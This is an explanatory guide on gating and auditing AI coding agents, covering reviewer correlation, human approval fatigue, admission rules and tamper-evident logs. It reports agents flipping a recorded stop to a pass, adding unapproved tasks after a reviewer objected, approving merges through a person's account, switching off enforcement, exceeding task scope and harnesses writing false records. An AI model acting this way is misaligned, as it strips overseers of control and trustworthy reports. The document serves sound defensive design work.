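*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a realistic value for r. Nine AI models labeled the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Together, the models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in the whole test.

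The next table applies that correlation to the discount-rule gate from the break-even example, with a second $15 reviewer of the same quality. Either reviewer can block the work, and each blocks 10% of sound work. The table assumes the same correlation for false blocks as for misses.

| Correlation between reviewers | Defects that both miss | Sound work blocked | Loss above which the second review pays |
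|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 19% | About $970 |
| 0.39 | 17% | 15% | About $1,430 |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | Never |

The first reviewer saved money when an undetected defect cost more than $366. For the second to save money, a defect must cost much more, even if the two reviewers' errors are independent, because the second finds fewer new defects for the same price.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. At a verification gate, a model reviewer will pass a wrong answer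 if it would have made the same mistake. In the same study, models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

Models also tend to share errors in law and forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

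A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the same 150 planted errors, in material that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger model rather than a different one. A smaller model from another company did no better than Claude.

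Evidence from outside the models may be more useful than another model's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one vote in a panel of model judges with the result of running tests on the code. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points where the panel had split by a single vote. It didn't change elsewhere, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. That is a good reason to let a sound test block work outright, since nine judges who share a mistake would outvote a test that counted as only one vote.

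### Human approval

People usually turn to human approval when neither tests nor model reviewers seem trustworthy enough. A person can notice that the agent solved the wrong problem, or that a technically correct change would break a promise to a customer, but whether they do depends on how they review the work.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 policies on how governments should supervise algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that all of them depend on people judging when an algorithm's output is wrong, which the evidence suggests people generally do poorly. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point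 to the official who was supposed to catch its errors. Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the system.

The study predates today's agents and concerns government decisions, but policymakers still rely on the same assumption. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

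Newer data on coding agents also suggests that people approve too readily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, the company commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

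Anthropic used these results to promote the automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own code. An engineer reviewing one payment upgrade is also in a different position from someone facing a sixtieth pop-up. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for any gate that requires frequent approvals. A high approval rate is hard to interpret afterwards, because careless and careful approvals look the same in the log.

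People seem to review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent presented for approval and 3% of its permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may reject them to refine them. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a team should ask for a few important decisions instead of many small ones.

### What a reviewer needs

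An approval means little unless the reviewer has the time, evidence, competence and power to refuse.

Reviewers need enough time to check what they're asked to approve. If the engineer would need most of a day to read all sixty files in the payment upgrade, half an hour isn't enough for her to approve the code as a whole. She could approve a narrower claim, such as that the refund calculation is correct.

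She should examine the results of the trial refunds, the changed payment code and the list of deleted tests before she reads the agent's explanation. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated check so that a persuasive justification can't influence the verdict. The check performed worse when the company included both those messages and the outputs of the agent's tools. The same precaution seems sensible for human reviewers, although the experiment didn't test them.

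Reviewing a change competently may require more than one person. The engineer can tell whether the code rounds correctly, but the finance department knows whether it's acceptable for a refund to arrive two days later than before. If either has to approve everything, they will be signing off on some things they can't judge well.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop the release. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which changes what can happen next. The engineer doesn't control a release that starts at 6 p.m. whether or not she has answered. She also has little control if she has to explain every refusal to an angry sales director.

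### Which check to use first

Deterministic checks should usually come first because they use few resources and their failures are easy to reproduce. They also keep later reviewers from wasting time on code that doesn't run. A model reviewer can then look for defects that can't be written as fixed conditions, and people can judge the remaining high-stakes or contested issues. Jarmak likewise recommends sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it.

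Suppose 100 of 1,000 completion claims are defective. Tests stop 60 of those, and a model reviewer stops half of the remaining 40. If neither blocks a sound claim, 920 claims remain, 20 of them defective. A person who read them all would find about one defect in every 46, and Anthropic's data suggests that such a reviewer would soon stop looking carefully. The person should instead see only the claims where a mistake would be serious, the checks give different results or the agent's instructions are ambiguous.

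This example may overstate how well the model reviewer performs. The defects that get past the tests are likely to be subtler than the ones the tests catch, so a reviewer that finds half of all defects may find fewer than half of those that remain. A team should measure each check on the work that reaches it.

For the payment upgrade, the tests would cover a charge and a refund in every currency and compare amounts with the listed price. A model reviewer in a fresh session, with access to the whole code base, would compare the changes with the supplier's migration notes and look for behaviour that the deleted tests used to cover. The engineer would then decide whether to accept those deletions, and the finance department would decide on any change to how refunds work.

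Some of these decisions are easier to make before the agent starts. If the finance department decides beforehand how to round partial refunds, an engineer can write a test for that rule, and nobody has to revisit the question during the run.

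## Writing the admission rule and making it binding

After choosing its checks, a team has to write an admission rule that states which results are needed to support a claim that work is complete, who may accept the claim and what happens when something is missing. The team also has to stop the agent from skipping or changing the rule, and instructions alone may not be enough.

### Eleven conditions

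In Nguyen and Tran's design, the agent doing the work can claim that it has finished but can't accept its own claim. A separate verifier accepts the claim only if eleven conditions all hold. These conditions fall into four groups.

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The claim fits the task | The recorded objective and success criteria match the current ones. The agent has filed a claim that the work is done, rather than partly done. No outdated information remains. |
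| The evidence is good enough | The verifier ran in the required mode. The evidence reaches a set minimum. |
| Someone is responsible | The record clearly names an owner and an accountable person. |
| Nothing is still open | No reason for a block remains. Difficult cases went to a diagnostic reviewer before anyone escalated them further. Someone has dealt with serious warnings or explicitly dismissed them. No repair is under way. Nobody is exercising a veto. |

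Most of these conditions concern the records around the work. The minimum for evidence is the main check on the work's quality, so it needs the most thought. If it requires only that all tests pass, the payment upgrade could meet all eleven conditions with its refund tests deleted. Nguyen and Tran accept that their design can't replace deterministic checks.

Each extra condition can also block sound work. If each of the 11 conditions wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, independently of the others, the gate would block 10.5% of them (1 − 0.99^11). A team that adopts the list should drop any condition for which it can't name a failure the condition prevents.

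The verifier records one of four outcomes:

- Success means that all eleven conditions hold.
- Blocked means that the claim isn't acceptable yet, but someone can still repair the work.
- Failed means that the work can't safely continue within the scope of the task.
- Skipped means that the verifier has withheld acceptance, but the system hasn't yet settled whether to repair the work or stop.

Without the "skipped" outcome, claims in that position would look like missing data. Going back to an earlier, safe version of the work doesn't count as success either.

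The verifier may read the work but not repair it. If it corrected a faulty file and then recorded a success, nobody could tell from the log whether it had checked the work or done it. It would also be judging its own correction, and models tend to rate their own failing code too highly.

### One claim, from block to admission

Nguyen and Tran illustrate the design with a short trace in which the verifier blocks a claim and then admits it after a repair. The payment upgrade could go through the same steps:

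1. Before the agent starts, the engineer records the objective and names herself as the owner. Her success criteria are that every charge matches the listed price, every refund matches its charge, and nobody deletes a test without her approval.
2. On the second evening, the agent files a claim that the upgrade is done, with its test results and a list of changed files. The shop keeps running the old code.
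3. The verifier compares the current tests with those from before the upgrade. Two refund tests are gone, and it finds no approval for deleting them. It records "blocked" with that reason and changes nothing.
4. A recovery record makes the engineer responsible for the repair and names the next action, which is to restore the two tests. Both fail, because the new library rounds partial refunds differently. The agent corrects the rounding and files a new claim.
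5. The verifier goes through all eleven conditions again, since the repair may have broken something that worked before. They all hold, and it records "success".

In Nguyen and Tran's design, a blocked claim can't return to the gate until the recovery record names an owner and a next action. Without that requirement, the agent could submit the same claim again and might get a different verdict.

If the supplier had withdrawn the new library on the second afternoon, the outcome in step 3 would have been "failed", because the agent couldn't have fixed that.

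### Tiers

Few teams would want to do all this to correct a product description. Nguyen and Tran therefore use at least three tiers. The last two columns of the table show how the online shop might apply them.

| Tier | Tasks it is for | Example in the shop | What the gate could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Narrow tasks with clear goals and little ambiguity | New product descriptions | An automatic check of prices and links |
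| Standard | Work with several steps, usually with up to two specialist agents | A new search filter | Tests on a clean machine and a model reviewer |
| Deep | High-risk or ambiguous tasks | The payment upgrade | The same checks, plus named approvals and a plan for undoing the change |

Every claim is checked, even in the light tier, so the price of the light check matters a lot. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 claims a month: 800 light ones at $1 each, 150 standard ones at $15 and 50 deep ones at $150. The total is $10,550. Checking every claim at the deep tier would cost $150,000. If people kept adding conditions to the light tier until it cost $10 per claim, the total would rise by about two-thirds, to $17,750, with no extra protection for payments.

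Something also has to assign the tiers. In Nguyen and Tran's design, the component that receives and routes requests does this, and unclear or low-confidence cases go to closer review. If an agent does the routing, it could put its own work in the light tier. It is safer to assign tiers using facts that a program can check, such as which files a change touches or whether it can move money. Changing a supplier's account number would then always go to the deep tier, even if it took thirty seconds. An agent could still raise a task's tier, but only a person could lower it.

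### Evidence for the design

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success. This is a rate per event rather than per job, and one job can produce several events. The payment upgrade, for example, would have produced one "blocked" and one "success". The rate doesn't measure how often the verifier was right.

Only 17 of the events came from production: nine successes and eight blocks. The full data set has 1,801 events, including one with no recorded outcome, and a single burst of reporting produced 1,762 of them.

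The log gives only a generic reason for each of the eight production blocks, so readers can't tell from it whether the gate works well or badly. The gate blocked work almost half the time, and any of those blocks could have stopped unready work or delayed sound work.

The system also had an advisory checker that ran in shadow mode, so it couldn't block work. It predicted a block 518 times, and only two of those predictions were confirmed. Only 1,548 of its 2,044 total predictions could be compared with a final outcome, so some of the other 516 block predictions may be unconfirmed rather than wrong. Even so, Nguyen and Tran had good reason not to let the checker block work.

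None of the checker's 1,526 "safe to proceed" predictions turned out to be a false pass, but this is weak evidence that it works. The sample contained only two known blocks, so a checker that approved everything would have made only two known mistakes.

The study has no cost figures and no comparison with work done without the gate, so it can't show that the gate is worth its cost. It is more useful as a list of conditions to choose from.

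### A workflow built on instructions

Abdo and Brom offer more evidence from real work in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (November 2026). They study nine pieces of work, which they call features, in seven of their own projects, ranging from scientific software to books and the paper itself.

In their workflow for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user approves a specification, a plan and a task list before any work begins. A main agent, the orchestrator, then gives each task to a new agent, the executor, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. If it finds a change not declared in any task, it is supposed to stop. Almost all of these controls are instructions to the model they are meant to constrain.

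The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. A program that synced the folder with cloud storage caused six of these. The orchestrator itself caused three by changing files outside any task, mostly at the authors' request. A verification command caused one, and the executor caused one by running a syntax check that left temporary files behind.

The check stopped the work only four times. In several other cases, the orchestrator noted a reason and carried on. Once it recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, so the count of 11 is a minimum.

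The orchestrator also added tasks to a list after it had been approved. It asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took a vague reply as consent and added four tasks to the list they had already approved. When a reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, the orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the authors. A rule could prevent this by tying each approval to one exact version of the task list, so that any addition needs a new approval.

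The reviewer agent produced 75 blocking findings in 111 reports. It reported at least one in its first review of 15 of the 20 documents. Only five reports were clean, although its instructions were to expect a clean report most of the time. Abdo and Brom can't tell whether the documents were usually faulty or the reviewer flagged too much, because nobody checked whether the findings were real.

The workflow called for one review per document, but the orchestrator often asked for more. In three projects, it requested 30 repeat reviews after reports that found no blocking problems. These repeat reviews used about half of all the reviewer's tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Six of the 30 found blocking problems, which could easily justify the cost if the problems were serious. But the documents had changed between reviews, so some of the problems may have been new.

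Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user the price of each repeat review and letting them decide whether to run it. A team could also limit repeat reviews to the parts that have changed. Neither idea has been tested.

The study had no control condition, so it can't show that the file lists kept the executor within its limits. The authors also designed the workflow, were its only users and analysed it with Claude Code. These weaknesses matter less for the failures it recorded, because even one attempt to rewrite a verdict shows that an agent which keeps its own records may alter them.

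### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Abdo and Brom borrow a distinction from *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for coding agents. A team can give the agent instructions and hope it follows them, write a detailed plan and trust the agent to build it, or use controls that the agent can't edit. Consort takes the last approach, with a fixed program that moves the work from stage to stage and a person who decides at every gate.

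Instructions do have some effect. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs that they could finish without touching anything else. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that also contains the only copy of some production passwords. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was allowed, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left that out.

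The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied other features of the tasks. With the same agent and model, stating the scope explicitly lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points, from 14.4% to 11.8%, and the difference could be due to chance. The software around the model mattered more. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing. A scope statement takes almost no effort to write, so it is worth including, but it won't reliably keep an agent away from the password file.

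*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of limit more directly. In eleven runs, one agent translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++ and another reviewed the code, in a loop. A program called CodeScribe enforced the limits in eight of those runs. The other three used Claude Code, with the limits stated only in the prompt.

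The prompt-only agents often ran past their limits, and one took 67 steps where the limit was 30. No agent under CodeScribe exceeded its limit, because the program enforced it. With Anthropic's Opus 5, both versions translated similar numbers of files. The enforced version cost $0.95 to $1.07 per file, while the two prompt-only runs cost $1.18 and $1.88.

That saving may not come from enforcement alone, since the two systems also handled commands and context differently. With the weaker Sonnet 5, the result reversed. Two enforced runs cost about $2 per file, while the only prompt-only run cost $1.12. The enforced agents spent much of their budget retrying failed commands, some of which CodeScribe had rejected. Strict limits can therefore be expensive if an agent keeps running into them.

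Code also enforces a weak rule as reliably as a strong one. CodeScribe's loop skips the review if the writing agent reports that its work is complete. People still had to accept the translated files afterwards. In a system without that approval, skipping the review would let the agents accept their own work.

The most worrying example comes from a company whose code-enforced gate worked as designed. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, a change could enter the company's main code only if the required tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. All 263 changes merged by people's accounts over the next two weeks met the rule, but for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's own account.

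In some of those cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, and the approvals all look the same. The rule was meant to ensure that a second person accepted each change, but the software could only check that the approval came from a different account.

Manji's account could also change the gate's settings. In the week before 3 October, agents switched off enforcement around individual merges. An agent can change a control if it has the password to it. Jarmak similarly points out, about a database incident, that a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities.

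For each line of an admission rule, a team can ask what would happen if the agent ignored it. An instruction is enough if the result would be a slightly untidy file, but if a customer would be wrongly charged, the team should remove the agent's ability to break the rule. For example, the payment agent doesn't need permission to release code, so it shouldn't have it.

### A short admission rule

The rule for the payment upgrade could fit on half a page:

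1. The agent may change only the payment code and its tests. It has no access to the release system, the approval accounts or this rule.
2. A claim must identify one exact version of the code and list every changed file and every changed or deleted test.
3. On a clean machine that the agent can't alter, all tests must pass. In every currency the shop accepts, a trial charge must match the listed price and a trial refund must match the charge.
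4. The engineer must have seen each payment check fail on deliberately broken code.
5. The engineer must approve every deleted test, and the head of finance must approve every change to how refunds work. They must use accounts that no agent can use.
6. If any evidence is missing, out of date or unclear, the release stays blocked.
7. The engineer owns every blocked claim and must choose the next step within one working day. If she is away, the head of engineering does it.
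8. After three blocked claims, the agent stops until the engineer decides whether to continue.
9. Any later change to the code needs a new claim. Only the engineer and the head of finance together can make an exception or change this rule, and they must write down why.

The numbers in lines 7 and 8 are only examples. A team that releases code every hour would need an answer in less than one working day.

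Line 4 guards against tests that pass because they never touch the new code. Dhruv and colleagues used a similar check. They deliberately altered each translated file and confirmed that a benchmark's result changed before they compared the unaltered file's result with the original program's. If no benchmark used a file, they labelled it "translated" rather than "verified". A team can use the same label for work its checks don't cover, and then decide whether a person should look at it.

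Line 9 gives people a proper way to change their minds. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no rule for requests they made during a round, which is partly why those requests ended up as undeclared changes.

The release system can enforce most of lines 1 to 6. It can refuse any version that lacks a passing result from the clean machine or any of the required approvals. Lines 7 to 9 depend more on people, although a program can count blocked claims and remind the engineer about them.

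The team can cut most of this for a lighter tier. The rule for product descriptions might require only that prices match the catalogue, links work and the shop's content editor handles anything that fails.

### Signs of a badly written rule

Abdo and Brom's reviewer agent used fixed lists of defects to check specifications and tasks written by people and agents. Its 75 blocking findings cite 90 defects. The most common were technical claims without proof (15), subjective acceptance criteria (11) and checks that nobody could run as written (9).

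"Refunds work properly" is a subjective criterion. Two reviewers could disagree about it, and an agent can always claim to have met it. "A €20 partial refund on a €59.99 order returns exactly €20.00" is much harder to dispute. Some criteria, such as whether an error message is polite enough, can't be made this precise, so the rule should name the person who decides.

An engineer can easily write a check that can't run. For example, the rule might require a test against the supplier's system when the clean machine has no connection to it. A fail-closed gate would then block every claim, and people would soon grant exceptions. The engineer can prevent this by running every check on the old code before the agent starts. Checks of existing behaviour should pass, and checks of new behaviour should fail.

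Frequent false alarms are another warning sign. More than half of the changes that Abdo and Brom's orchestrator flagged came from the synchronisation program. Their check used file sizes and modification times, so a changed date alone could trigger it. They suggest comparing file contents and declaring in advance which other programs may change the files, though they haven't tested this.

A rule can also specify exactly when to block a claim but not what happens next. The payment upgrade might then sit finished but unreleased while the engineer waits for the finance department, which assumes she is fixing it. As the supplier's deadline gets closer, someone will be tempted to release the upgrade without the missing approval. If the rule names an owner and sets a time limit, someone is more likely to resolve the block before then.

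## Deciding what the audit trail must record

The admission rule for the payment upgrade already produces some records, such as the clean machine's test results and the engineer's approvals. The team still has to decide which of these to keep, what else to record, and when to delete the records. Two days of agent work can generate thousands of pages, and nobody will need most of them. A record is worth keeping if it helps someone resume interrupted work, find the cause of a failure, undo an action, or answer to an auditor, a court or a customer.

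### What each use requires

Abdo and Brom resumed interrupted work from their logs. To do this, an agent needs the last accepted version of the files, the remaining tasks and a list of everything it has already done outside the project, so that it doesn't, for example, charge a card twice. It doesn't need its abandoned drafts. Once the job ends, the team can delete most of the records kept for resuming it.

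To find the cause of a failure, an investigator needs to know what the agent saw at each step as well as what it did. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent reasoned badly or never received the information it needed. For this reason, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, records the full input to every model call. Signatures and permanent storage add little for this purpose, since the team can discard these detailed records once it has fixed the fault.

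Undoing an action requires an exact list of changes and the values they replaced, but not the agent's reasons. An entry such as "corrected 412 refunds" is no help without the refund numbers and amounts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a log that includes a database call but leaves out the query and the data it returned.

An auditor, a court or a customer will want to know which rule applied, who approved the action and on what evidence. They rarely need every intermediate step, but they may need the failed attempts. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. Nian and colleagues point out that if the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the policy.

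One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a person must approve every refund above €500 and the log has no field for the approver, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents complied, however many events it contains. The team should therefore choose fields based on the questions it expects to have to answer. It must also keep any records the law requires.

### A minimum record

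Eight fields cover most of these needs. The entries below are invented and describe one event in the payment upgrade.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and run | Payment upgrade, run 3, event 212 |
| Versions | The exact model and version 4 of the agent's instructions |
| Action | Changed the expected refund in one test from €20.00 to €19.99 |
| Evidence cited | Supplier's migration notes, March edition |
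| Verdict | Accepted under version 2 of the admission rule |
| Approver | Head of finance, from an account no agent can use |
| Time | 14 October, 16:42 |
| Preceding event | Fingerprint of event 211 |

Suppose that in November a customer returns part of an order and receives €19.99 instead of €20.00. The payment system's record of the refund identifies the version of the code that calculated it. The gate's entry for that version records the verdict "success" and cites a test run on the clean machine. One test in that run expected €19.99. A search for the last change to that test finds event 212, in which the agent lowered the expected amount and cited the March edition of the supplier's notes, which predates the supplier's correction of its rounding rule in May.

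The agent had followed an outdated document, and the head of finance had approved the change on the same basis. The team can now correct the code and look for every other event that cites the March edition. If the action field had contained only "edited a test file", the search would have ended there. The evidence field matters just as much, because the order of events doesn't show which ones depended on which. (In research synthesis, the same field links a claim to its source.)

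*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record that separates what the agent proposed, what the system ran and what changed as a result. This separation is useful for refunds because the payment service may reject a request or carry out only part of it. The record also shows which agent delegated the work to which. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

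Fixed fields also make a trail easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation, but ruling out 78 irrelevant matches could easily take someone an afternoon.

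### Who should write the record

An agent's explanation of its reasons is also text generated by the model, and it is not guaranteed to describe what led to the action. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* reports that the advertising agency Rise is testing ad-buying agents with a log from the technology company PubMatic. The log time-stamps every change and stores its details, and staff can also ask why the agent made it. The stored details are evidence of what happened. The agent's explanation is a useful lead, but someone should check it against the brief and the data the agent had at the time.

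A record from the system that carried out the action is stronger than the agent's own record because the agent can't write it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. In March, the firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server for each email with an attachment. An auditor compares records from the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

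For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway shows the delivery, but the approval server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor can't tell whether the email was approved, and it would be wrong to report a violation. The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the extra one, or a person may have used the same account.

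Real logs have gaps too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records kept by harnesses, the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a widely used harness called SWE-agent saved a record that left out tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

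Careful readers miss many altered records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records. The best AI reader noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. The researchers then kept a second log outside the harness to record the harness's traffic with the model and the programs it ran. On a later set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

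The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so nobody knows how well this works over two days. The second log also needs to cover actions as well as messages. When a harness falsely reported to the model that a failing test had passed, the message log contained the same false report, but the test program's result code showed the failure in all 11 cases.

Most teams can get part of this benefit from systems they already have. The online shop's payment service keeps its own list of charges, and the release system logs each release. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) go further in *Agent-Native Applications*, proposing that agents reach tools and data only through a layer that checks permissions and writes the audit events. For the payment upgrade, it would probably be enough to check once a day that every charge in the agent's log appears in the payment service's list, and vice versa.

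### Hash chaining

The last field in the minimum record contains a fingerprint of the preceding event. This technique, called hash chaining, makes later changes to the trail visible. It works as follows:

1. The recorder writes the first entry and runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to write another entry with the same one.
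2. The recorder copies that fingerprint into the second entry, then computes a fingerprint of the whole second entry.
3. It repeats this for every new entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team.
5. An auditor later recomputes the fingerprints from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones and the outside copies.

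In symbols, if H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry n is:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes €19.99 to €20.00 in event 212 to hide the mistake, the event's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in event 213. But the person could make the chain consistent again by recomputing event 213 and everything after it. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes about its own audit chain, only an outside copy can reveal such a rewrite.

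Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what a chain misses without an outside copy by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contained its fingerprint. It also never detected a fork, where someone keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different party. Both versions are internally consistent, so the only way to detect the fork is to compare them with a fingerprint published earlier.

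A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 runs passed the chain's verification. If the payment agent records that it tested refunds in yen when it didn't, the chain will preserve the false entry.

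A second writer is therefore more important than a stronger seal. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain is enough for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. They recommend publishing fingerprints on a public blockchain only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone they both trust. The shop could email the latest fingerprint to its accountant every evening.

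### When the result is right but the evidence is wrong

A team that checks only results may never notice that its records are poor. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) compared ordinary agent workflows with versions that used MATRIX, a program that records the rules and facts each decision relied on and the evidence supporting each completed task.

In the first test, a model had to decide what to do in five invented workplace scenarios, using 13 policies, drafts, expired exceptions and research notes. Salas ran each scenario three times. Both the ordinary workflow and the main MATRIX version chose the expected action in all 15 runs. But in six runs, the ordinary workflow cited documents that had no authority over the decision. For a proposal involving biometric data, for example, it relied on a research note. The main MATRIX version made no such errors, although a version that checked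 every scenario cited an irrelevant exception in two runs.

The six errors came from only two scenarios, each repeated three times. MATRIX also made a separate model call to judge which documents applied, and that call may explain the improvement better than the record-keeping does.

The second test was a six-task approval of a new supplier, in which one task lacked the evidence its rule required. The ordinary workflow marked everything complete in all three runs, even though the model had already reviewed its plan. MATRIX kept the task open each time. In a follow-up, it requested the missing evidence, checked it and closed the task, and the failed first attempt stayed in the record.

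In the third test, a privacy rule changed after the work was done. Both workflows ended up complying with the new rule in all three runs. MATRIX had recorded which task depended on the old rule, so it repeated only that task in each run, three in total. The ordinary workflow had no such record and repeated all six tasks each time, 18 in total. Salas designed the ordinary workflow to be cautious in this way, so the sixfold difference isn't a general estimate of how much work such records save. But the difference is a practical reason to record evidence even when the result is right. In the payment upgrade, the same kind of record would let the engineer recheck only the work that relied on the March notes.

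In a further test, Salas wrote a rule for deciding whether a set of documents was complete, then applied it to 30 sets that AI agents had prepared separately. The rule blocked all 30, although seven were complete. After a repair, it admitted only 3 of 20 complete sets in another collection. MATRIX enforced the rule exactly as written, so better records wouldn't have helped.

All of these tests were small and synthetic, and Salas didn't measure time or expense. They show that poor evidence can go unnoticed when results are correct, but they can't show how often that happens in companies.

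### Locating the faulty step

A detailed trail is less useful if nobody can find the error in it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, models given only the output of each step identified the responsible agent in 51% to 54% of cases but the faulty step in only about 13%.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that four models from 2026 located the critical step in 41% to 44% of cases on average, apparently counting an answer as correct if it was up to three steps early. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the same models located it in only 13% to 23% of cases. In *DoVer* (2025), better instructions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's older GPT-4o from 6% to 24%.

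People also find this hard. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes manual tracing as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. It adds that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous because finding that step may take substantial knowledge of the field. A failure can also have several causes. In the refund example, someone could reasonably blame the agent's choice of document, the supplier's error or the approval.

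An investigator often needs to know what went wrong more than exactly where it started. With the run's record, the three AI readers in Dai and colleagues' study named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. A panel of five people named it on 11 of 14 tasks. Those runs were short, so success rates would probably be lower on a two-day job. A team can make long runs easier to search by recording which version passed each gate. If the tests for an error passed at noon and failed at two, the investigator can start with the record of those two hours.

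### What recording costs

Writing the entries takes very little computing. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the system then sealed and signed a batch. Recording 10,000 events would therefore take roughly three and a half seconds and 5 megabytes. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding an entry to a plain list, but it still handled about 44,600 events a second. Percentages can also mislead when the overhead is fixed. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites a study in which recording added a few seconds per machine, whatever the size of the job.

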